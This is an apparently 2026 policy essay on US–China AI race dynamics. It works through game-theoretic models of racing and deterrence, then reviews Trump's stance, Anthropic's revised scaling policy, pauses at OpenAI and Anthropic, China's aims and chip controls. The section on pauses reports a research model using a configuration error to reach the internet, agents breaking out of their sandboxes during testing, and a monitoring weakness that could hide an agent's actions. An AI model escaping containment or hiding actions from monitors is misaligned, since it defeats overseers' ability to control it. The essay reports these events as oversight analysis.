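A developer may believe that racing could end in catastrophe and still have a good reason to race. If its rival will carry on regardless, slowing down gives up the prize and removes only part of the danger. How strong this reason is depends on how large the danger is and what the developer expects its rival to do, so a rival's fears matter even if we only want to predict what American companies will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, shows how these factors affect the decision, but it can't supply estimates of them.

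### A game with invented numbers

The game below is an illustration, and nobody has measured its numbers for real developers. Two developers compete for a prize worth 10, and each chooses to race or slow down. If they make the same choice, they get 5 each. If only one slows down, the other gets the whole prize. A catastrophe subtracts 100 from each developer's payoff, whoever causes it. Its probability is zero if both slow down, q if one races and 1.5q if both race.

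On average, a developer can expect these results:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer slows down | 5 | −100q |
| Developer races | 10 − 100q | 5 − 150q |

Suppose the rival slows down. Racing then wins an extra 5 and costs 100q in expected damage, so it pays if q is below 5%. If the rival races, joining in still wins an extra 5, but the developer adds only half of q to a danger that already exists. That costs it 50q, so racing pays if q is below 10%. There are therefore three cases:

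- Below 5%, racing is better whatever the rival does, though both would be better off if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 5% and 10%, each developer wants to do what the other does. This is an assurance game, which other writers call a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game.
- Above 10%, slowing down is better whatever the rival does.

These thresholds aren't comparable to real estimates such as Hubinger's, because they assume a catastrophe is ten times as bad as the prize is good. If the catastrophe were a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the thresholds would fall to 0.5% and 1%.

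The thresholds also depend on how much danger the second racer adds. If it added none, joining a race would always be the better choice, and no amount of fear would make a developer slow down alone. People who say that someone else will build it anyway assume something like this. If the second racer doubled the danger, both thresholds would be 5% and there would be no assurance game.

### Trust, and a rival who isn't afraid

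In the middle range, a developer has to guess what its rival will do. The table gives its results for three values of q:

| | q = 2% | q = 6% | q = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| It races alone | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| It slows down alone | −2 | −6 | −8 |
| Both race | 2 | −4 | −7 |

If q is 8% and the rival slows down with probability p, slowing down is worth 5p − 8(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 2p − 7(1 − p), so slowing down is better when p is above 25%. If q is 6%, p must be above 67%. A less worried developer expects to lose less by racing, so it must be much more confident that its rival will slow down before it will do the same. If two developers both put q at 6% and each thinks the other has a 50% chance of racing, both will race.

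Suppose now that the two developers disagree about the danger, and one believes q is 8% while the other believes it is 2%. The sceptic gets more by racing whether the other slows down (8 against 5) or races (2 against −2). The worried developer can see this, so it expects −7 from racing and −8 from slowing down alone, and it races too. By its own estimate, this raises the chance of catastrophe from 8% to 12%, which lowers its payoff by 4, but half the prize is worth 5.

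Both developers may race even if neither is a sceptic. If both believe q is 8%, but each is convinced that the other believes 2%, both will race and expect −7, although each would gladly have slowed down with the other. So it matters whether American developers know what their Chinese counterparts fear. An American who knows only that Gao Wen opposed restrictions in Hong Kong may conclude that China will race regardless, and may miss that he made an exception for systems that could rewrite their own goals.

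### Racing to the Precipice

The best-known formal model of an AI race is older than OpenAI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their teams can't choose whether to race, only how careful to be. The model has four main parts:

- **Capability** is how good a team is at building AI. Chance gives each team a value between zero and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.
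- **Safety level**, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and each team chooses its own.
- **The winning rule** subtracts a team's safety level from its capability. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- **Enmity**, e, is how much a team minds losing. Its own success is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's success 1 − e. At an enmity of 1, a rival's perfectly safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

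Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to the maximum of 1, so more rivals or more enmity means less safety.

They also solved the model for teams that know their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Putting a maximum capability of 2 and an enmity of 1 into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

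| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams make a race more dangerous, as one would expect, but more surprisingly, so can more information. A leader that knows a rival is just behind has more reason to cut corners than one that doesn't know how close its rival is. With full information, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, so it can be careful when it is comfortably ahead but takes almost no precautions in a close race.

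Neither result holds in all cases. When enmity is low and skill matters little, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Adding teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%.

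Enmity is the part of the model that best fits Amodei's position. Since he fears a Chinese lead even if China keeps control of its AI, his enmity towards Chinese projects must be high. In this model, a team with high enmity takes more risks than one that wouldn't mind losing, even if both fear disaster equally.

### Luck and secrecy

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, which *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds to a version of the model with two states. In this version, a number called decisiveness measures how reliably a small advantage wins the race. When decisiveness is low, the weaker state has a real chance of winning. As decisiveness rises without limit, the model approaches the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

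Emery-Xu and colleagues found that making everyone's capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when decisiveness is high. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, this happens above a decisiveness of 6. Below that, public information is safer because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and those that learn they are close gain little by cutting corners. They also found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

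They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the Americans and British could predict much better what building a bomb would require. Spending grew enormously, secrecy tightened, and the Americans went ahead with the first test although Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

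Four other cases fit their predictions about how much risk a state that is behind will take:

| | Small gap with the leader | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities secret | Low risk (South Africa's nuclear programme) | High risk (race for long-range missiles) |
| Capabilities public | High risk (space race) | Low risk (Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty) |

In the missile case, the most instructive one, the United States raced against a Soviet lead that did not exist. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Americans quickly built up their forces instead. By 1961 they knew that they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. These cases only illustrate the model, since Emery-Xu and colleagues picked them for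 that purpose.

Bauschard's remark that a lead in September can vanish in October suggests that small leads in the AI race decide little at present. Recursive self-improvement could change that, since a developer a few months ahead might then gain a permanent lead. If so, information about who is ahead would become more dangerous at the same time as developers wanted it most.

Outside evaluators could still be useful. Information about capability is dangerous in both models, but in the game with invented numbers it helps to know whether the rival is slowing down. An inspector inside a laboratory would learn both, and it might be wise to tell rivals only whether the laboratory is slowing down.

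Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered what happens if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Both states then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. If winner and loser matter equally to safety and enmity is at its maximum, safety can fall by half when nobody knows anyone's capability. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so this version seems to fit AI better than one in which only the winner's product is dangerous.

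### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote about companies instead of states in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They began with the ordinary reasons companies make safe products: customers prefer them, courts award damages, and regulators can punish carelessness. They thought these reasons were weaker in AI, because customers can't judge how safe a complex model is and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

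They therefore treated safety as a collective action problem, in which companies would be better off if all took care but each is tempted not to. They named five things that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to something in the game above:

| What helps | In the game |
|---|---|
| High trust | A higher chance that the rival slows down |
| Shared upside | A bigger reward when both slow down |
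| Low exposure | A smaller loss for the developer that slows down alone |
| Low advantage | A smaller gain for the one that races alone |
| Shared downside | A worse result when both race |

Exposure strongly affects the thresholds. Suppose a developer that slows down alone keeps 3 of the 10 instead of nothing, and the racer gets 7. The thresholds then fall from 5% and 10% to 2% and 4%, so a developer that puts q at 6% would slow down without needing to trust anybody. A developer with a comfortable lead is in roughly this position, which is one way to understand Amodei's condition that democracies slow down only by as much as they lead.

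Askell and colleagues also questioned whether being first matters as much as people assume. Later entrants to a market can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and sometimes do better. The AI race may also have no finish line, in which case developers would be competing only to stay ahead. They would still have reason to hurry, especially when the gap between them was small, but losing a few months would be less decisive than in *Racing to the Precipice*.

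### Which game are the United States and China playing?

Many people who want the United States to race describe its contest with China as a prisoner's dilemma, or reason as if it were one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that more concern about AI wouldn't help, because a government that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that military predominance was at stake. He thought any arms control agreement would be extremely unstable in a tight race because either side could easily break out of it.

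Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept his premises and reject his conclusion. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
2. If that is true, a rival that sees it coming has reason to attack the project before it succeeds, even at the risk of war.
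3. Losing control of a system that can defeat every army would be fatal to the country that built it. Such a system would probably also have improved very fast, leaving little time to learn how to control it.
4. Even if control holds, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own democracy.
5. A government that understands all this would rather that nobody built it, and will build only if it expects its rival to.

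This situation is an assurance game, in which each side does best if both hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same.

A government that worries about losing control of superintelligence might still build it. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if it doesn't, and it regards a controlled Chinese superintelligence as just as bad as an uncontrolled one. It then builds to avoid the larger risk. If the 20% fell below 10%, it would stop, even if its fear of losing control stayed the same.

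The argument works best against people who share Aschenbrenner's premises. It is weaker against Mensch or LeCun, who don't expect a superintelligence of this kind. Katzke and Futerman also assume that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI, and that this difference would let other countries check that nobody was running one. That assumption seems doubtful in 2026, since the companies that sell chatbots are also automating AI research.

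The writer Hunter Ash defends the view that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma by contrasting superintelligence with nuclear weapons. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, and can threaten to fire back if attacked. He argues that building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, so a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. He therefore thinks an agreement would make sense only for people who put the chance of doom well above 50%.

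A philosophy teacher answered him on the forum LessWrong in 2026, in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm of doom and q the chance that the winner loses control. If the rival pauses, building is worth (1 − q)W − qD, and pausing is worth zero. The two are equal when

q = W / (W + D)

Ash's 50% threshold is right only if doom is exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. Above the threshold, each side prefers to pause if the other does. The algebra is correct and rebuts Ash's claim about the percentage, but not his point about retaliation, because a country that pauses while its rival secretly builds can still lose everything. The teacher concedes that the hard part is making each side sure that the other is pausing.

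RAND, an American research organisation, has tried to state the dispute neutrally. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give the country that gets there first a payoff of A and the other a payoff of B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost, c. A country that doesn't accelerate against one that does has a chance x, below one half, of being first anyway. The result is a prisoner's dilemma if

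(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and an assurance game if c is the larger. With a first prize of 10, nothing for coming second and x at 25%, the left side is 2.5, so an expected cost above 2.5 would be enough to make cooperation stable. A country still does better to accelerate if its rival does, however large c is, because in this model the second racer adds no danger.

Abraham and colleagues also let the two countries choose repeatedly until artificial general intelligence arrives. Cooperation is then possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can punish a cheat by racing from then on. Cooperation is easier when the breakthrough is unlikely to come in the next round and when going slowly together earns more in the meantime than racing together. If the signatories of the July letter are right that automated AI research is close, the threat of future punishment is becoming less effective.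 Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, found that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

### Deterrence instead of trust

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction, in which neither side has to trust the other. AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, for example by cyberattack, so a state that sees a rival about to gain a dangerous lead can threaten to disable the rival's project. Knowing this, neither state tries to gain such a lead. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents this as a description of incentives that states already have, not a call for attacks.

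In the game with invented numbers, suppose that the threat of sabotage limits a lone racer's payoff to 5 and leaves the other developer with 5 as well. A developer then gains nothing by racing and adds danger, so slowing down is better at any q above zero. But a threat works only if someone is prepared to carry it out, and the game's payoffs leave out the war that might follow. Katzke and Futerman start from the same vulnerability to sabotage and count it among the main dangers of a race.

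In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see deterrence as promising because it would slow both sides, but they doubt it could halt progress permanently. They also point out that if laboratories became very hard to sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

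### When the leader wants to stop and the follower doesn't

The United States and China are not equally advanced in AI, but most of the models above treat the two sides as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model them as unequal. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and ask how bad that catastrophe must be, relative to a safe victory, before each state would rather pause.

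When the winner takes everything and uncertainty about the technology is low, their formulas make the race between two equal states an assurance game if a catastrophe is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as victory is good. Both states race if the ratio is lower and pause if it is higher. In a second case, with the same assumptions, a catastrophe is twice as bad as victory is good, and one state has a lead that would win it the race 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The leader does best to pause whatever the follower does, since it still wins 62% of the time if the follower races. The follower does best to race, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up.

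Roussel and colleagues call this case "subversion". It is close to what Amodei fears from China, though in the model the leader pauses anyway. A larger lead makes the leader more willing to slow down and the follower less willing. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an earlier study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is somewhat more reassuring, at least about moderately hostile rivals, because in its model the follower doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up.

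Although the paper's title refers to a moratorium, a state that "pauses" in its model can still win the race, so pausing is more like the slowdown Amodei wants than a ban. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments' fear of losing control is rising, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence is mostly American and British, and includes President Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

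Reasonable people disagree about which game applies, largely because they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be compared with losing. Nobody knows how Xi or Trump would estimate either. We can't tell which game applies from the fact that both countries are racing, because they would race in a prisoner's dilemma and also in an assurance game without trust. We would learn more if one side seriously offered to slow down if the other did, since the other side would gain by keeping that bargain only in an assurance game.

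### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players, but a real slowdown would have to include several American companies, at least as many Chinese ones, and perhaps Mistral and the Gulf developers once they catch up. Each additional developer makes it harder to trust that all the others will slow down. At q = 6%, a developer needs to be 67% sure that its rival will slow down, so it slows down if it is 80% sure. If it has two rivals, is 80% sure of each independently, and thinks that one racer is enough to make the agreement fail, it is only 64% sure of both, so it races. Roussel and colleagues also expect that more players would leave less room for a pause.

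In the models, each side's progress also comes only from its own work, although followers can copy the leader through published research, distillation or theft. If a follower gets much of its progress by copying, a slowdown by the leader also slows the follower, so the leader loses less by slowing down than it does in the games. This effect would end once the follower caught up, and it is weaker for a company like DeepSeek that does original research. Copying also makes racing less attractive, because the billions a leader spends to get ahead may also improve its rival's next model. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough second-mover advantage would change their results.

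A follower might also accept help openly. *The IAEA Solution*, another study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In some circumstances neither side gains by breaking it. Amodei's export controls instead withhold technology from the follower.

Finally, each country contains several players with their own interests. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies, but Trump rejected the slowdown that several American companies wanted. Roussel and colleagues mention elections every four years, which reward a president for results that arrive before the next vote. Because bankruptcy limits a company's losses, a company that causes a disaster may lose only 20 when society loses 100. Replacing 100 with 20 raises the game's thresholds from 5% and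 10% to 25% and 50%, so the company would race at levels of danger that ought to stop a government.

That doesn't apply to extinction, which would kill the company's staff along with everyone else. But even then a chief executive's interests can differ from a country's. A reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might die of old age if it is long delayed. Such a person could take the danger entirely seriously and still want to hurry.

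## Has rivalry changed what developers and governments do?

American officials give rivalry with China as their main reason for refusing to slow AI down. President Trump would probably refuse even without that rivalry, because he also calls the danger a hoax. American companies have been less predictable. In February 2026, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause because of its competitors, but in November it delayed a new model while those competitors continued. OpenAI interrupted its training twice and cancelled a release.

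To judge how much rivalry explains a decision, we can ask whether the decision would have been different without the rival. We can't test this directly, but people sometimes provide evidence by giving a second reason that would have been enough by itself, or by doing something that doesn't fit the reason they gave.

### Trump's refusal

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's first essay on pacing, a reporter asked Trump whether the AI industry should slow down or accept regulation. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some rules but described none. He said unnamed "negative forces" were warning about things that won't happen.

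A few days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had put the argument about China more plainly, according to Axios: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Bessent assumes China will race, and in the game described earlier, a player who is sure its rival will race may race too, even if it is fairly worried. But he was guessing, because nobody had offered Beijing a joint slowdown.

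Trump doesn't seem worried about the risks of AI. Mint reports that on 14 September he told Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". If he believes this, he would have no reason to slow AI development even if China had no AI industry. Garekar (2026) adds in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump's allies call warnings about AI overblown or self-serving, and that Congress is too divided to act.

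President Trump's policy on chips also fits poorly with a single-minded race. In December 2025 he allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American hardware. That argument is reasonable, but relying on it would be a large gamble for a president who thought the winner of the race would take everything.

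Trump repeated his position on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, which Xi Jinping chaired. He called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News organisations disagree about what kind of regulation he then opposed. In Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, he opposes any "robust" regulation, but Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) and the longer transcript in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) have "globalist". If "globalist" is right, he was rejecting international rules and leaving himself some room for American ones.

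Rivalry with China therefore explains the form of Trump's refusal better than it explains why he refuses. The rivalry gives him a reason to distrust any rule that other countries would help to write.

### The promise that Anthropic loosened

The 2025 version of Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, in practice, this meant Anthropic would pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

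On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which gives a collective action problem as the reason. If one developer paused and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

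An appendix sets out what Anthropic will still do, depending on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
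| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

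A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could squeeze two years of AI progress, at the rate of 2018 to 2024, into one.

The table omits a close race against a careless rival, in which Anthropic does not promise to delay. This is also the most likely case. Amodei says that leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence that no one is about to catch up. The other condition for a delay requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. Most Chinese developers publish few safety results, so a Chinese company that had tested its model thoroughly but not published the results could release Anthropic from the promise.

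The appendix names no country, and carelessness at Meta or xAI would have the same effect as carelessness at DeepSeek. The policy is therefore weak evidence that fear of China in particular changed what Anthropic does.

The change was also somewhat smaller than it looked. A footnote in the 2025 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *responsible scaling policy v3* disagreed about whether the company had ever promised to pause alone. One cited an earlier description of such policies, under which a developer would delay "if needed", and thought it odd to read that as "unless other groups are not also delaying". The main text of the 2025 version does read most naturally as a promise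 to pause whatever others do, but version 3.0 made the footnote's exception the general rule.

Competition explains why Anthropic didn't want to be bound by strict rules that its rivals lacked, but the company had faced competitors since 2023. It probably rewrote its policy in February because those rules could soon apply. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The old policy imposed extra duties once that threshold was crossed.

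Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, so the policy sets a minimum. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, kept the appendix on competitors. Anthropic's actions in November went beyond the policy's minimum.

### Pauses that happened anyway

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026 without waiting for China, or for each other:

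| Company and time | What it held back | Stated reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Release of Mythos | The model's hacking skills | About four months |
| OpenAI, summer | Training of its models | The break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | A research model had reached the internet | Less than a month |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model failed internal safety standards | Cancelled |
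| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | Security and alignment, not an incident | At least six weeks |

In August Anthropic also stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks, by its own account.

OpenAI's pauses appear to be temporary stops to fix known faults. After the September incident, in which a model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. OpenAI fixed the previously unknown flaws they found, barred internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions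 from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

The security work also took people away from products. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

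Altman's position on acting alone has shifted. On 11 September, Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that he had told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI valuta di frenare l'AI, ma solo con gli altri laboratori* took this to mean that OpenAI would slow down only if the others did. Two days later, Altman wrote that the benefits of a slower pace would outweigh the drawbacks and that competitive pressure did not excuse recklessness. According to UDN's *OpenAI執行長奧特曼：放慢腳步≠停止發展AI*, he thought American companies could take safety measures first but would need Washington's help abroad, because Chinese rivals might not follow. By the end of November, he was telling investors that slowing down had already done real harm to OpenAI's competitive position. Outsiders can't easily check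 this, since nobody knows what GPT-6.1 Astra would have earned, but it would be odd for a chief executive to tell investors this if it weren't true.

No accident forced Anthropic's November delay. Amodei announced in his second essay that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November to January. He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of capabilities engineers have moved to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller research projects continue and will recover some, but not most, of the lost time.

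Anthropic also now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on more capable successors. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

*Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a hostile account of the essay, reports that he called the six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is that long, six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it, which is consistent with his rule that democracies should slow down by no more than their lead. The legal waiting period would use up more. If nothing made up for the lost time, applying it to two or three generations of models would use up a six-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller, since older models could still help with research during the wait.

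Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the November delay was much of a sacrifice. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. The company listed its shares on 19 November, eleven days before the essay, and released new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before the listing. Its shares rose about 7% on the day of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

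These points about how little an outsider can check are fair, but the same article contains the best evidence that the delay was real. In October, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had put off pretraining by more than a month, in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. It also warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" because of the wait over Mythos.

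So rivalry hasn't prevented short pauses, although it may have limited their length. All of them were far shorter than the extra year or two Amodei would like for alignment research, and China is one of the three reasons he gives against stopping altogether. thezvi, who thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei's other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that developers can build it safely, suggest that he wouldn't. If so, he would oppose a full stop even without competition from China, which explains only why he won't slow down much further alone.

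### Is China racing to build general AI?

Bessent and Amodei both assume that China would move ahead if the United States slowed down. That could be true because the Chinese government has decided to build artificial general intelligence first, or because Chinese companies keep improving their models. The evidence for the government's ambition is much weaker than the evidence for the companies' progress.

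Beijing's main AI policy promotes the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan for putting AI into industry, science, consumer products and public services. The plan aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, and sets no date for general AI. Local officials have similar priorities. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the July conference in Shanghai, reports that Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability. Those targets give a mayor more reason to get local factories using a decent model than to help a laboratory reach superintelligence a few months sooner.

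Xi has also promoted openness in his speeches. He told the Shanghai conference that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS countries. Kristy Loke, one of the four contributors to the conference report, thinks this emphasis on openness is an implicit rejection of the idea that a lead of a few months could be decisive. A government that planned to win by such a lead would be foolish to encourage its companies to publish their best models.

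Some of those companies do want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that its goal was AGI. According to Graylin and colleagues, the company is now working on models that handle images and sound as well as text because it considers this necessary for AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards artificial superintelligence.

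Graylin found that Chinese laboratories tend to define AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term goal among several. That definition isn't very different from OpenAI's, which is AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, so its modest wording shouldn't reassure Americans that Chinese laboratories are aiming at something else.

DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, and its valuation depends partly on expected government support. Beijing could therefore be funding an attempt to build general AI without having announced one.

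Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who wrote about emergency protocols with Zeng Yi, is the best-known critic of the idea that the United States and China are in an AI race. In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could help to create one. In his account, Americans who believe in the race cut corners and restrict China's access to chips. Chinese officials then conclude that AI must be as decisive as the Americans think, and start racing too. He and Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that the language of a race could be dangerous even if no race was under way.

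His critics reply that companies can race without orders from the state, as DeepSeek and Alibaba seem to be doing. They add that intentions can change faster than anyone can build a data centre, so a cautious American might plan for what China could do. They also argue that it is hard to tell whether a country is unwilling to race or unable to, and that Chinese developers might behave more like OpenAI if they had twice as many chips. Practitioners in Shanghai described Huawei's AI chips as about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and Chinese developers still train their strongest models largely on Nvidia hardware outside China.

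But these replies support a weaker claim than Bessent's. Amodei's condition is met if Chinese companies would keep improving their models during an American slowdown, and they would. Bessent's claim that "nothing else matters" holds only if China is pursuing an advantage so large that no other danger could outweigh it, and there is little public evidence of that. Reports in July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on exports of its most advanced models suggest that it is starting to treat them as strategic assets, though the laboratories' leaders said they had felt no pressure to close their models.

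### Chips and copying

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. Graylin says these controls and American blacklists of Chinese companies have replaced tariffs as China's main grievance, and that the request he heard most often was to take companies off the lists. Amodei's plan would tighten the controls.

The official reaction was harsher than the polite statement Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun made on 15 September. On 14 September, when a journalist asked him about the calls to slow down, he said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served nobody's interests. According to Mint, the Global Times accused Amodei of trying to curb China's development through technological barriers and called his approach a "silent AI Cold War". It also argued that excluding China from global AI innovation would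 raise the risk of losing control of the technology.

Several people whom Graylin met in Shanghai made a more specific version of that argument. They said that if the United States cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories have more computing power, because a laboratory with few chips is likely to skip safety tests. These tests do take a lot of computing power, but a company that gets more chips may use them all to build a better model. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as a matter of complying with the rules, so they seem unlikely to use many extra chips for it.

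American supporters of the controls argue that they slow China down. Congressional projections suggest that China will not make a chip as good as the H200 until 2028, and until then its developers must use weaker chips or rent foreign ones. Critics reply that the controls push Chinese companies to develop their own chips and more efficient methods, which China will keep even if the United States later lifts the restrictions. Graylin judges that the policy "is working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". That seems about right for chips, though it leaves open whether the delay is worth the loss of trust.

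In November the Commerce Department introduced a rule on rented chips that requires data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil to have an American licence to supply advanced AI chips to their customers. The rule is meant to stop China from using American chips remotely, according to Business Standard. It may hurt Moonshot, which has allegedly trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in South-East Asia.

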